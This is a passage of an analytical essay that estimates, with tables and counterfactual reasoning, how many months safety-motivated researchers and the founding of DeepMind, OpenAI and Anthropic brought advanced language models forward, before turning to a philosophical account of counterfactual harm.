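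This is close to the estimates for GPT-3 and RLHF and a little shorter than the one for the transformer. The agreement only mildly supports it, because all of these estimates rest partly on guesses about rivals' chances of success. The dates when followers finished their own models are a firmer check. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper, so if OpenAI had not existed, the wait for such a model would probably have been at least that long. It could have been shorter if Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford had built one somewhere else.

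Safety-motivated researchers account for little of the eight months. Without their work on grading steps, o1 might have come out about a month later (range zero to three months), mainly because OpenAI would have had less experience judging mathematical reasoning. That estimate might double if Schulman, who coauthored the verifier and step-grading papers, counts as safety-motivated.

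## Effects through money, rivalry and new companies

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the groups that followed o1 most quickly, did not exist before 2023. They started in the rush after ChatGPT. A timeline of papers leaves out effects like this. It can show when somebody had an idea, but not when a company decided to increase its spending on that idea a hundredfold, or when a few of its researchers left to start a rival.

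### ChatGPT's effect in weeks

In early 2023 Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano, who were also arguing about whether RLHF had made ChatGPT possible, tried to estimate how much investment ChatGPT's release had added. Habryka estimated $10 billion, based on the race it had set off between Google and Microsoft and the rise in OpenAI's value. Christiano thought this was far too high and asked how much investment there was in total. Habryka guessed $200 to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside large companies such as Google. By Habryka's estimates, the release therefore accounted for 2% to 5% of total investment.

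Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly, and said he could probably agree with that. He guessed that a 2 to 5% increase would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money lasted only a year. Including the release's other effects, he estimated one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16.

The small percentages depend on Habryka's large total, which another commenter thought was inflated. If four technology companies each invested $50 billion and spent a third of it on salaries averaging $300,000, each would employ about 55,000 people to work on AI. That seemed implausible for companies with 100,000 to 200,000 employees. The commenter guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. An extra $10 billion is a 20% increase on that total, which comes to eight to ten weeks at Christiano's exchange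 rate.

### Why the effects can add up to more than the total

Christiano's first objection was that too many things could be given this much credit: GPT-3, GPT-4, better graphics chips, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest. He said that the sources of variation in AI investment had to add up to 100%, "not 100000%".

He later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. Shares of variance must add up to 100%, but the effects themselves needn't. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how far a quantity typically strays from its average. When the causes are independent,

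total variance = effect₁² + effect₂² + effect₃² + …

Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could then each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100², and each would explain only 1% of the variance. The sizes of their effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation, but the effects mostly cancel because some raise investment and others lower it.

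This made Habryka's claim easier to defend than he had thought. He had estimated that the success or failure of products accounted for $50 to $125 billion of variation, and had tried to show that ChatGPT could be responsible for $10 billion of that, or 8 to 20%. Squaring those shares gives only 0.6 to 4% of the variance. But the rule applies to independent causes, and ChatGPT could hardly have existed without something like GPT-3. The rule also doesn't show whether another product would soon have had the same effect.

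### Why their estimates differ

Habryka thought the new money would have an unusually large effect, because much of it would go directly towards artificial general intelligence rather than applications. He estimated that this would multiply the effect by three to five, with a lot of uncertainty. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from his belief that extra investment attracts more investment, and from a small chance that ChatGPT had made racing between companies much worse.

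There is some evidence of this racing. Karen Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them and they declared a "code red". They then merged Google's two main AI laboratories to build Gemini. Habryka also worried that rivalry between two such large companies would make regulation harder. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't.

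The biggest disagreement is probably about what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Christiano thought GPT-4 would probably have got people's attention if ChatGPT hadn't. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and released it on 14 March 2023. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT brought it forward by 15 weeks. Christiano's estimate then implies that ChatGPT brought more advanced systems forward by 7 to 27% of those 15 weeks, while Habryka's implies 53 to 107%.

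In a separate online exchange, a critic of the AI companies argued that 100% should be the minimum, because money, staff and AI's own help with research all compound. Another participant replied that these would all have arrived anyway, and that if each came three months sooner, the final result could come at most three months sooner. This seems right if the excitement would otherwise have started three months later.

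The same participant described two ways investment might respond to a product. Once companies get excited, they may need a fixed amount of time to raise money, hire people and build data centres, in which case an earlier start brings everything forward. Or investors may base their funding on what the best models can do, in which case ChatGPT's release date hardly matters once GPT-4 exists. The participant thought the truth was somewhere in between. The leading laboratories already had enough money to work at close to full speed during those few months. Governments also took notice sooner.

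### What investors did next

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, roughly as much as in 2022. They spent about $240 billion in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend around $650 billion that year. Some of this was for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but AI accounts for most of the growth. OpenAI's valuation grew even faster, from about $29 billion in early 2023 to $852 billion by May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

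Even if Christiano was right about the number of weeks, $10 billion now looks small compared with these sums. The four companies' spending grew by about 63% a year between 2023 and 2026. If all of that spending had come four weeks later, they would have spent about $24 billion less in 2026, and with a 16-week delay, about $91 billion less. Christiano suggested asking how many dollars were moved forward in time, and by how long, which is a better question than how many dollars ChatGPT created.

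The later figures don't show how much of the growth ChatGPT caused. Spending on buildings and equipment stayed flat for a year after the release, perhaps because data centres take time to plan or because executives were waiting for better models. Some of the money was also being arranged before the release. Microsoft was negotiating a further large investment in OpenAI by October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out.

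The release of ChatGPT brought more advanced systems forward by an estimated five weeks, with an 80% range of one to fifteen. The central estimate assumes that a third of the 15-week gap carried through to those systems. There is little evidence that anyone released ChatGPT for the sake of safety, so we can't conclude that safety-motivated researchers caused the speedup.

### How DeepMind began

Worry about AI played a much clearer part in the founding of the companies. DeepMind, the oldest of the three, began in London in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its founders, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of engineered diseases.

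Some of DeepMind's early money came through people who also worried about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in later rounds and joined the board. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that Tallinn had been sceptical about the danger until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant in March 2009. Tallinn told Semafor that he invested "to displace money that doesn't care".

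Tallinn ended up with about 1% of DeepMind, so his money was probably not decisive. DeepMind did little to speed up language models in its first nine years, when it was best known for programs that played games. Its largest effect on language models may have been to frighten other people into starting OpenAI.

### How OpenAI began

The evidence about OpenAI is unusually good because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins in May 2015, when Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", run as a nonprofit. A month later he added that "safety should be a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to the whole plan. Both the archive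 and OpenAI's own history of the dispute show that in November 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

These emails are better evidence than anything the founders said later, since they were private and written when no lawsuit was at stake. But Altman was asking for help from Musk, who was known to fear AI, so he had a reason to stress safety. The emails also show intense rivalry. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would get "whipped" unless it hired the best people in the world. OpenAI raised its new staff's salaries by $100,000 each after hearing that DeepMind was about to make them large counteroffers. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes an email in which two of the founders recalled Musk's worry that DeepMind's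 chief executive, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship". By 2017 they had a similar worry about Musk. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports their warning that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

At the trial in 2026, Musk gave a simpler account. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. OpenAI's lawyer did not dispute that advanced AI was dangerous. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), the lawyer argued that Musk wanted to profit from it at least as much as anyone at OpenAI, and implied that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge. Other evidence in the case supports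 part of Musk's account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook.

The verdict doesn't help decide between these accounts. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

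Altman and Musk therefore count as safety-motivated when they founded OpenAI, because both gave safety as a reason at the time. That doesn't make everything the company did later safety-motivated. Money from people worried about AI also mattered. OpenAI (2024) says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats advanced AI as a major risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. If the $90 million includes that grant, Musk and the foundation together provided roughly half of the donations.

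### How Anthropic began

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. Semafor's sources say the group left partly because they thought OpenAI gave safety too little attention. Hao agrees but thinks Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. One person who left with him told her that the group felt it was "on a clock", because their scaling laws implied that each new model would cost far more to train than the last, so a new company would soon be unable to catch up.

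Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive (MergerLinks, 2021). Anthropic was open about its plan to advance capabilities. MergerLinks quotes Amodei as saying that the company would make advances towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them for people's benefit, though he expected to concentrate on research at first.

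Tallinn told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up development. In 2023 he said that his plan to steer AI through investment had failed.

### The case against Anthropic's founders

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety community, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that Anthropic's founders had been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. He called his post a countercase rather than a balanced analysis. In his view, the founders sped up AI first by rapidly scaling up language models at OpenAI, then by founding a company that competed on capabilities. He thought each step had brought advanced AI so much closer that nothing else they did could make up for it.

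In his most interesting argument about OpenAI, Ellen suggests that if the safety researchers had refused to scale up GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested, and OpenAI might have lacked the computing power for GPT-3. Microsoft was considering a $1 billion investment in 2019, and Bill Gates was the last important person there who had doubts. Hao reports that OpenAI's work on video games and robotics did not impress Gates, because he wanted a system that could read books and answer questions about them. In April a few researchers showed him an improved GPT-2, which eased his doubts enough for the deal to go ahead.

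This is possible, and it would make GPT-2's effect much larger than a comparison of papers suggests. But Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever also wanted to scale up language models, as Ellen acknowledges, so Gates might have seen a similar demonstration a few months later. Microsoft had also been courting OpenAI for years. In 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That is hard to reconcile with Meena and Character.AI, which both came before ChatGPT.

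His evidence about Anthropic is more mixed. The company first trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by holding it back, probably delayed the public's discovery of chatbots by several months. After talking with Amodei, Moskovitz and the writer Gwern Branwen both believed that Anthropic would avoid releasing models that advanced the frontier. In April 2023, however, the press obtained a presentation to investors in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. By October 2024 Anthropic had released a model that could read much longer documents than ChatGPT could, another that many programmers preferred, and an early agent that could operate a computer. Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance.

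An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but did not have time to go through the claims individually. Responding to the criticism of investors, Tallinn said he thought Amodei could easily have raised the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. Tallinn's investment therefore changed who owned the company and where the profits would go, but probably not how fast it grew. Ellen accepted that the money was probably available elsewhere, but thought Anthropic would have found it harder to recruit if the safety community had opposed it.

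It is also hard to tell whether progress would have been slower without Anthropic. Its founders were already working on large models at OpenAI. If they hadn't left, OpenAI would have kept some of its best researchers, and GPT-4 might have come out sooner. But a third strong competitor gave OpenAI and Google another reason to hurry and gave investors another company to fund. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), a blog post from the month when Anthropic's plans to raise up to $5 billion became known, said that "Doomsters are de facto the greatest accelerationists". That may be true of the founding of companies, but the post doesn't compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

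### A history without the worriers

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined such an alternative. In this story nobody takes the danger of advanced AI seriously, so DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. The transformer still appears because translation researchers want it. Cloud companies sell language models as dull office software, and in about 2025 businesses discover how useful they are. Nobody trains a very large model until hobbyists discover the benefits of scale by accident. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies then quietly copy the idea, using chips that have become much cheaper. By 2027 they have almost caught up with the real world, having done very little work on safety.

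The author admits that the story isn't evidence, and its outcome depends heavily on one assumption. In the story, regulators and production problems push the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, into licensing its technology to other firms, so chips are plentiful when demand finally takes off. The absence of safety researchers wouldn't make that more likely. With the actual supply of chips, the late starters would have caught up more slowly. Ellen argues more generally that a world that started later would have had fewer chips, because companies that buy more chips also cause manufacturers to build more factories.

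Still, the story shows how pass-through can shrink over time. Suppose spending on AI doubles every year in one world, and in another it starts two years later but triples every year because the chips are better and the returns are obvious. The second world begins with a quarter of the first world's spending and catches up in about three and a half years (ln 4 / ln 1.5), which eliminates the two-year delay. Christiano believes something like this would have cancelled most of the benefit of slower progress. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly a real late starter would catch up.

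### Estimating the effect of a company

A company can have a larger effect than any paper because it changes many things at once. A company that raises billions of dollars buys chips, trains engineers, bids up salaries and alarms its rivals, so more of what later systems need arrives early. This means a company's pass-through should be higher than a single technique's.

The effect is also much harder to estimate, because no one was building a similar company in 2015 whose progress could be compared with OpenAI's. The three companies aren't independent cases either. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI largely in response to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so without DeepMind there might have been no OpenAI or Anthropic. The plans of OpenAI's founders are little help, since Sutskever told Musk in 2016 that they lacked the key ideas for building AI and that ideas mattered more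 than large computing clusters.

A rough estimate of OpenAI's effect can start from the 15 months that the field would have waited for a model like GPT-3 without safety-motivated researchers. Without OpenAI, the field would also have lacked ChatGPT and a company willing to release such products quickly, so the public might have waited one to two years longer for a comparable chatbot. But Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever were ambitious and might have started a similar company without any fear of AI. If the chance of that was one in two, fear of AI brought public chatbots forward by 6 to 12 months on average, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to three years. This estimate already includes most of the effects of GPT-3, RLHF and ChatGPT, so adding it to the estimates for those advances would count the same months twice.

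## Adding up the speed-up

Without safety-motivated researchers, the field would have waited perhaps 15 months longer for GPT-3 and eight months longer for RLHF. The resulting speed-up for a system as capable as GPT-6 Astra depends on pass-through, which here means the fraction of each delay that would have remained in 2026.

### How much of the progress came from ideas

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law that treats better algorithms as extra compute to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), while the compute used for training doubled about every six months. In a typical year, models therefore gained about two doublings of effective compute from larger training runs and 1.4 from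 better algorithms.

These rates put a rough ceiling on the pass-through of ideas. If every algorithmic improvement had come a year late while budgets grew on schedule, models would have been 1.4 doublings behind. At 3.4 doublings a year, that is a delay of 1.4 / 3.4 = 0.42 years, or about five months. Delaying a single technique by a year would usually have set models back much less.

The same arithmetic gives compute a share of 0.58. Ho and colleagues also calculated the shares with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. By that method, compute scaling accounts for 60 to 95% of the gains. Between a 2016 LSTM and GPT-3, larger models and datasets account for about 89% of the improvement.

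The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, now guesses in Epoch AI's newsletter that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, counting better data and the later stages of training. His 80% range is twofold to fiftyfold, which would put the ceiling between 0.33 and 0.74. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate closer to the original figure, with the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error falling by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

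Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms is also somewhat artificial. In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, 88% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes, the transformer and DeepMind's corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more on bigger budgets. A new method therefore helps less if it arrives while budgets are small. The decision to spend more, which was the safety-motivated researchers' main contribution to GPT-3, mattered more than its share of 0.58 suggests, because it also increased the benefit from such methods.

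### Could someone have trained GPT-2 in 2005?

If chips had been a strict limit, no idea could have mattered until the chips were ready. The blogger dynomight tested this with GPT-2, which took roughly 10²¹ operations to train. From 2004 to 2008 the world's most powerful computer was BlueGene/L, a $290 million machine at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. By November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

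10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴) = 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days

Real training runs reach only part of a machine's top speed, so several months would be more realistic. One of the blog's readers also doubted that anyone could have collected GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text in 2005.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* describes a similar exercise for a much larger model. Someone could have trained a model as big as GPT-4 in three months with the graphics cards of 2012, but they would have needed 16 million cards costing about $5 billion. The chips OpenAI used for GPT-4 cost about $400 million.

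So the hardware existed long before the models did, but nobody had a reason to spend that much on it. Dynomight contrasts this with the moon landing. In 1961 engineers knew the physics and could justify a huge budget, but in 2000 nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost or how useful the result would be. Cheaper chips let researchers run small experiments, and good results attracted more people and money, which led to more ideas. If that is right, many of the ideas came when they did because compute had become cheap.

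A technique that arrives too early in this process may not be useful until later. Ho's examples are RLHF and reasoning training, which would plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2. Christiano's failed 2017 prototype is consistent with this. RLHF's pass-through is therefore probably low.

GPT-3 is different because it showed other companies what a large model could do. Dynomight argues that with AI "the most dangerous thing is the demo", because people who have seen a result know it is worth paying for. An earlier demonstration can lead every rival to spend sooner, so GPT-3 should have a higher pass-through than RLHF.

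### What one more researcher adds

Economists often assume that the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to some power, λ. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted this model to the chess program Stockfish, for which they had unusually good data, and found a λ of 0.39. At that value, doubling the effort would speed up progress by only 31% (2^0.39 = 1.31).

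That figure is a loose guide to the effect of adding people, because Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day. Their estimates for other software are too imprecise to help; for computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from a value of about 0.4, which the calculations below also use for lack of a better estimate.

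*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) explains why returns to extra researchers diminish. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as much, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Researchers also can't run an experiment until they have the results it depends on. Trammell adds that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, because people who think alike have the same blind spots. Safety-motivated researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had often read the same essays and worked with the same people, so they were probably quite good replacements for one another.

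Researchers also need computers, and it is unclear how far either can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Measured in raw compute, a 1% rise in the relative cost of researchers went with a 2.6% rise in compute per researcher, so compute seemed to replace people easily.

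They then counted how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of the largest models. The cost of each one had risen faster than wages as models grew, but the companies had not cut back on them. By this measure, researchers and large experiments could hardly replace each other, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If people and large experiments do have to grow together, someone who influences the computing budget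 matters much more than an additional researcher.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that most estimates of what research effort achieves come from years when compute was growing fast. They probably overstate the effect of research by including some progress that came from bigger computers.

### How much of GPT-3's delay would have lasted

Suppose a model like GPT-3 had come out 15 months late, in August 2021. Developers would have been behind in compute by a factor of 4.1^1.25, or about 5.8, at the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use, 4.1-fold a year. If budgets had then grown at the usual pace, developers would still have been 15 months behind in 2026.

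But the late starters would have had cheaper chips, so their budgets might have grown faster. If their budgets had grown fivefold a year, the gap would have shrunk to about 2.2-fold after five years, which is 6.6 months of normal growth, or 44% of the original delay. At sixfold a year, the gap would have closed by then.

Nobody knows which growth rate is closest. Christiano expects that catching up would have cancelled most of any delay. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and late starters could not have bought more chips than existed. Our central estimate is that 40% of the delay would have lasted. Multiplying that by compute's share of progress, 0.58, gives a pass-through of 0.23, with a range of 0.05 to 0.6.

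Even if a fifth of later progress depended on RLHF, the pass-through would be only 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. The fifth is a guess, and may be too high, since R1-Zero learned to reason without human feedback, or too low, since customers who liked ChatGPT paid for much of the work that followed.

For the indirect effects, the lead time is the 15 weeks between ChatGPT and GPT-4, of which perhaps a third carried through. Safety-motivated researchers supplied the RLHF but probably not the decision to release ChatGPT, so they get 40% of the credit in the central estimate. The pass-through is therefore 0.33 × 0.4, or 0.13. They get credit for none of the 15 weeks in the low estimate and all of them in the high estimate.

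### The estimate

Each cell gives the low, central and high values, and each speed-up is the lead time multiplied by the pass-through.

| | Lead time (months) | Pass-through | Speed-up (days) | Measured | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws and GPT-3 | 6 / 15 / 36 | 0.05 / 0.23 / 0.6 | 9 / 105 / 657 | Dates of rival models; growth in compute | Lead time; how much of the delay would have lasted |
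| RLHF | 1 / 8 / 20 | 0.02 / 0.08 / 0.3 | 1 / 19 / 183 | Dates of rival papers and chatbots | Lead time; pass-through |
| Indirect effects | 3.5 / 3.5 / 3.5 | 0 / 0.13 / 1 | 0 / 14 / 105 | Gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Pass-through; share of the credit |
| Simple sum | | | 10 / 138 / 945 | | |

For example, GPT-3's 15 months is 456 days, and 456 × 0.23 = 105 days. The scaling laws don't have a separate row because the wait for GPT-3 already includes them. The work on grading reasoning steps would add about nine days if it brought reasoning models forward by a month and 0.3 of that carried through. That pass-through is higher than RLHF's because rivals have had less time to catch up, and because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

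The sum of the low values and the sum of the high values are both much too extreme, because reaching either would require every input to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors in GPT-3's lead time and pass-through are independent, its speed-up has an 80% range of about 18 days to 13 months.

After a small deduction for overlap between the advances, safety-motivated researchers brought a system like GPT-6 Astra forward by about four months, with an 80% range of one to fifteen months. If John Schulman counts as one of them, RLHF's lead time rises to a year, which adds ten days. He also led the team behind ChatGPT, so the group's share of the credit for it would double, adding another two weeks. The central estimate would then be about five months.

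| What is missing from the imagined world | Later systems delayed by | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI | 3 to 4 days | 0 to 3 weeks |
| All safety-motivated researchers | 4 months | 1 to 15 months |
| The fear of AI that led to OpenAI's founding | 3.6 months | 0 to 18 months |
| Both the researchers and the founders' fear | 5.6 months | 1 month to 2 years |

Without OpenAI, the public might have waited one to two years longer for a good chatbot, so the estimate for the founders starts at the midpoint, 18 months. A company affects both algorithms and spending, so the only reduction is for catching up, and multiplying by 0.4 gives 7.2 months. There is an even chance that a similar company would have been founded without the fear of AI, which halves the estimate to 3.6 months.

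This covers only OpenAI, because the effects of DeepMind and Anthropic are too uncertain to put in months.

### Why the effects don't add up

Removing OpenAI's safety-motivated researchers would have delayed GPT-3 by about ten months, which comes to 70 days once pass-through is applied. Removing only DeepMind's would not have delayed it, because OpenAI published first. Removing both groups would have delayed it by 105 days on the same basis, 35 more than the sum of the separate effects, because DeepMind was the most likely to build such a model if OpenAI didn't.

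Diminishing returns have the same result on a larger scale. With a λ of 0.4, losing 1% of all researchers slows progress by about 0.4%. Measured this way, everyone's contributions add up to 40% of progress, even though there would be no progress without researchers. The remaining 60% depends on having a research community, and measuring the effect of losing each person separately misses it.

Adding up the speed-ups from different advances makes the opposite error of overstating the total, because delays can run at the same time. If GPT-3 had come out 15 months late, other groups would have had 15 more months to work on preference learning, and the extra wait for a well-behaved version of GPT-3 would have been shorter than eight months. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among technical improvements. Multiplying the gains they measured one at a time predicts that a modern transformer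 is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure in the same experiments was 7.9.

The effects of the researchers and the companies also overlap, so their separate estimates can't simply be added. If nobody had feared AI, there is an even chance that OpenAI would never have existed, which would have caused a delay of 7.2 months. Otherwise, a similar company would have existed without safety-motivated researchers, and the delay would have been about four months. The average of the two delays is 5.6 months, whereas adding the estimates of 4 months for the researchers and 3.6 for the companies gives 7.6.

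### Christiano's estimate of himself

Christiano also estimated that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. He called both this figure and his estimate of a few days wild guesses, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of about three and a half years (1,278 days) is 3.8 days.

The method used here gives a similar answer. If Christiano alone had not been at OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving would still have wanted to train language models on human feedback, and he was if anything more convinced of the idea than Christiano. RLHF might then have come six weeks later, and 42 days × 0.08 is about three days. This is only weak support for Christiano's figure, because the six weeks is a guess made after seeing his answer.

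A few days is small compared with the group's four months, but very large for one person. *GATE* puts the number of AI researchers at about 50,000, extrapolating from a count of 20,000 people who wrote machine learning papers in 2019. An equal share of progress would be 0.002% each, so Christiano was claiming about 150 times the average. With a λ of 0.4, losing an average researcher for three and a half years would delay progress by about 15 minutes. These numbers are compatible with Christiano's guess that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten.

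Some colleagues probably had a larger effect. Dario Amodei could direct much of OpenAI's computing budget. If GPT-3 would have come four months later without him, the same pass-through gives a speed-up of about four weeks.

### The argument from headcount

Christiano also argues more generally that safety research can't have sped up AI by much. Safety researchers were a small fraction of the field, they weren't trying to speed AI up, and extra researchers bring diminishing returns. If there were 200 of them among 50,000 researchers, removing that 0.4% of the workforce would slow progress by 0.16%, or two days over the whole period.

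Two days for the entire group is hard to believe when Christiano allows four for himself. The estimate wrongly treats the 50,000 people as interchangeable. Most of them worked on things like image recognition or robotics, and their absence would hardly have affected GPT-3. If instead 300 people mattered for large language models and 30 of them were safety-motivated, progress without those 30 would have been 1 − 0.9^0.4, or 4.1%, slower. The delay would have been 53 days by the end of the period, or about three weeks by 2026 if 40% of it lasted.

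These headcounts are invented, but they illustrate what the four-month estimate requires. To produce a delay of that size, each of the 30 would have had to count for about nine ordinary colleagues. This is plausible because the group included people who decided what OpenAI's largest computers were used for, an influence that headcount doesn't measure. It would be absurd for a random sample of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises a related objection to relying on headcount, that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

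Critics of the headcount argument usually counter that safety work can be unusually good for business. In an online debate, one of them cited RLHF, saying it let OpenAI turn "weird text predictors" into a product that almost anyone could use. Another participant replied that safety research would speed up AI substantially only if it were better at raising profits and capabilities than research aimed directly at those things, which he doubted. He did think it plausible that people worried about safety had sped up AI a great deal by working on capabilities directly.

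The estimates above mostly support him. RLHF accounts for 19 of the 138 days of speed-up and GPT-3 for 105. But the critic's point is fair over a shorter period. RLHF may have brought the first popular chatbot forward by several months, and its effect looks small here mainly because rivals had until 2026 to catch up.

### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time between its low and high values and keeps the others at their central values.

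| Input | Range | Total speed-up (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through of GPT-3 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 56 to 307 |
| Lead time of GPT-3 | 6 to 36 months | 75 to 285 |
| Indirect effects | 0 to 105 days | 124 to 229 |
| Pass-through of RLHF | 0.02 to 0.3 | 124 to 192 |
| Lead time of RLHF | 1 to 20 months | 121 to 168 |

Christiano and Habryka argued at length over whether supervised training could have replaced RLHF. The answer mostly affects the last row, where it changes the total by less than seven weeks. Whether Google or Microsoft would have built something like GPT-3 in 2021 matters more than four times as much.

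GPT-3's pass-through matters most, and the evidence for it is the weakest. It depends on how fast companies would have increased their spending if they had started late. If spending had grown fivefold a year, nearly half of the delay would remain in 2026, and if it had grown sixfold, none would. Researchers might narrow that range by measuring how quickly spending grew in companies or countries that did start late, compared with the leaders at the same stage. Better records of who published what can't narrow it.

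## From speed-up to counterfactual harm

Safety-motivated researchers brought a system like GPT-6 Astra forward by perhaps four months, but we can't tell from that estimate alone whether they did harm. The speed-up did substantial harm if people would have used those months to make AI safer. Otherwise it did little harm, and it may also have brought some of AI's benefits sooner. Four months is too long for the researchers to say that they made no difference, but far too short for critics to say that advanced AI wouldn't exist without them.

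### Harm as a difference

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. The philosopher Erik Carlson calls this probably the most widely held account of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, explains that to apply it, one imagines the closest possible world in which the event didn't happen and asks whether the person is better off there. The size of the harm is the difference in the person's well-being between the two worlds. Feit (2023), in *Bad Things*, points out that the account covers lost opportunities as well as injuries, so missing a promotion can harm you, as falling downstairs can.

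Harm in this sense doesn't imply blame. Feit discusses the philosopher Ben Bradley's conditions for any good account of harm, one of which is that it shouldn't assume harming is wrong. Even a hurricane can harm people. So proof that researchers had made people worse off wouldn't show that they had acted badly.

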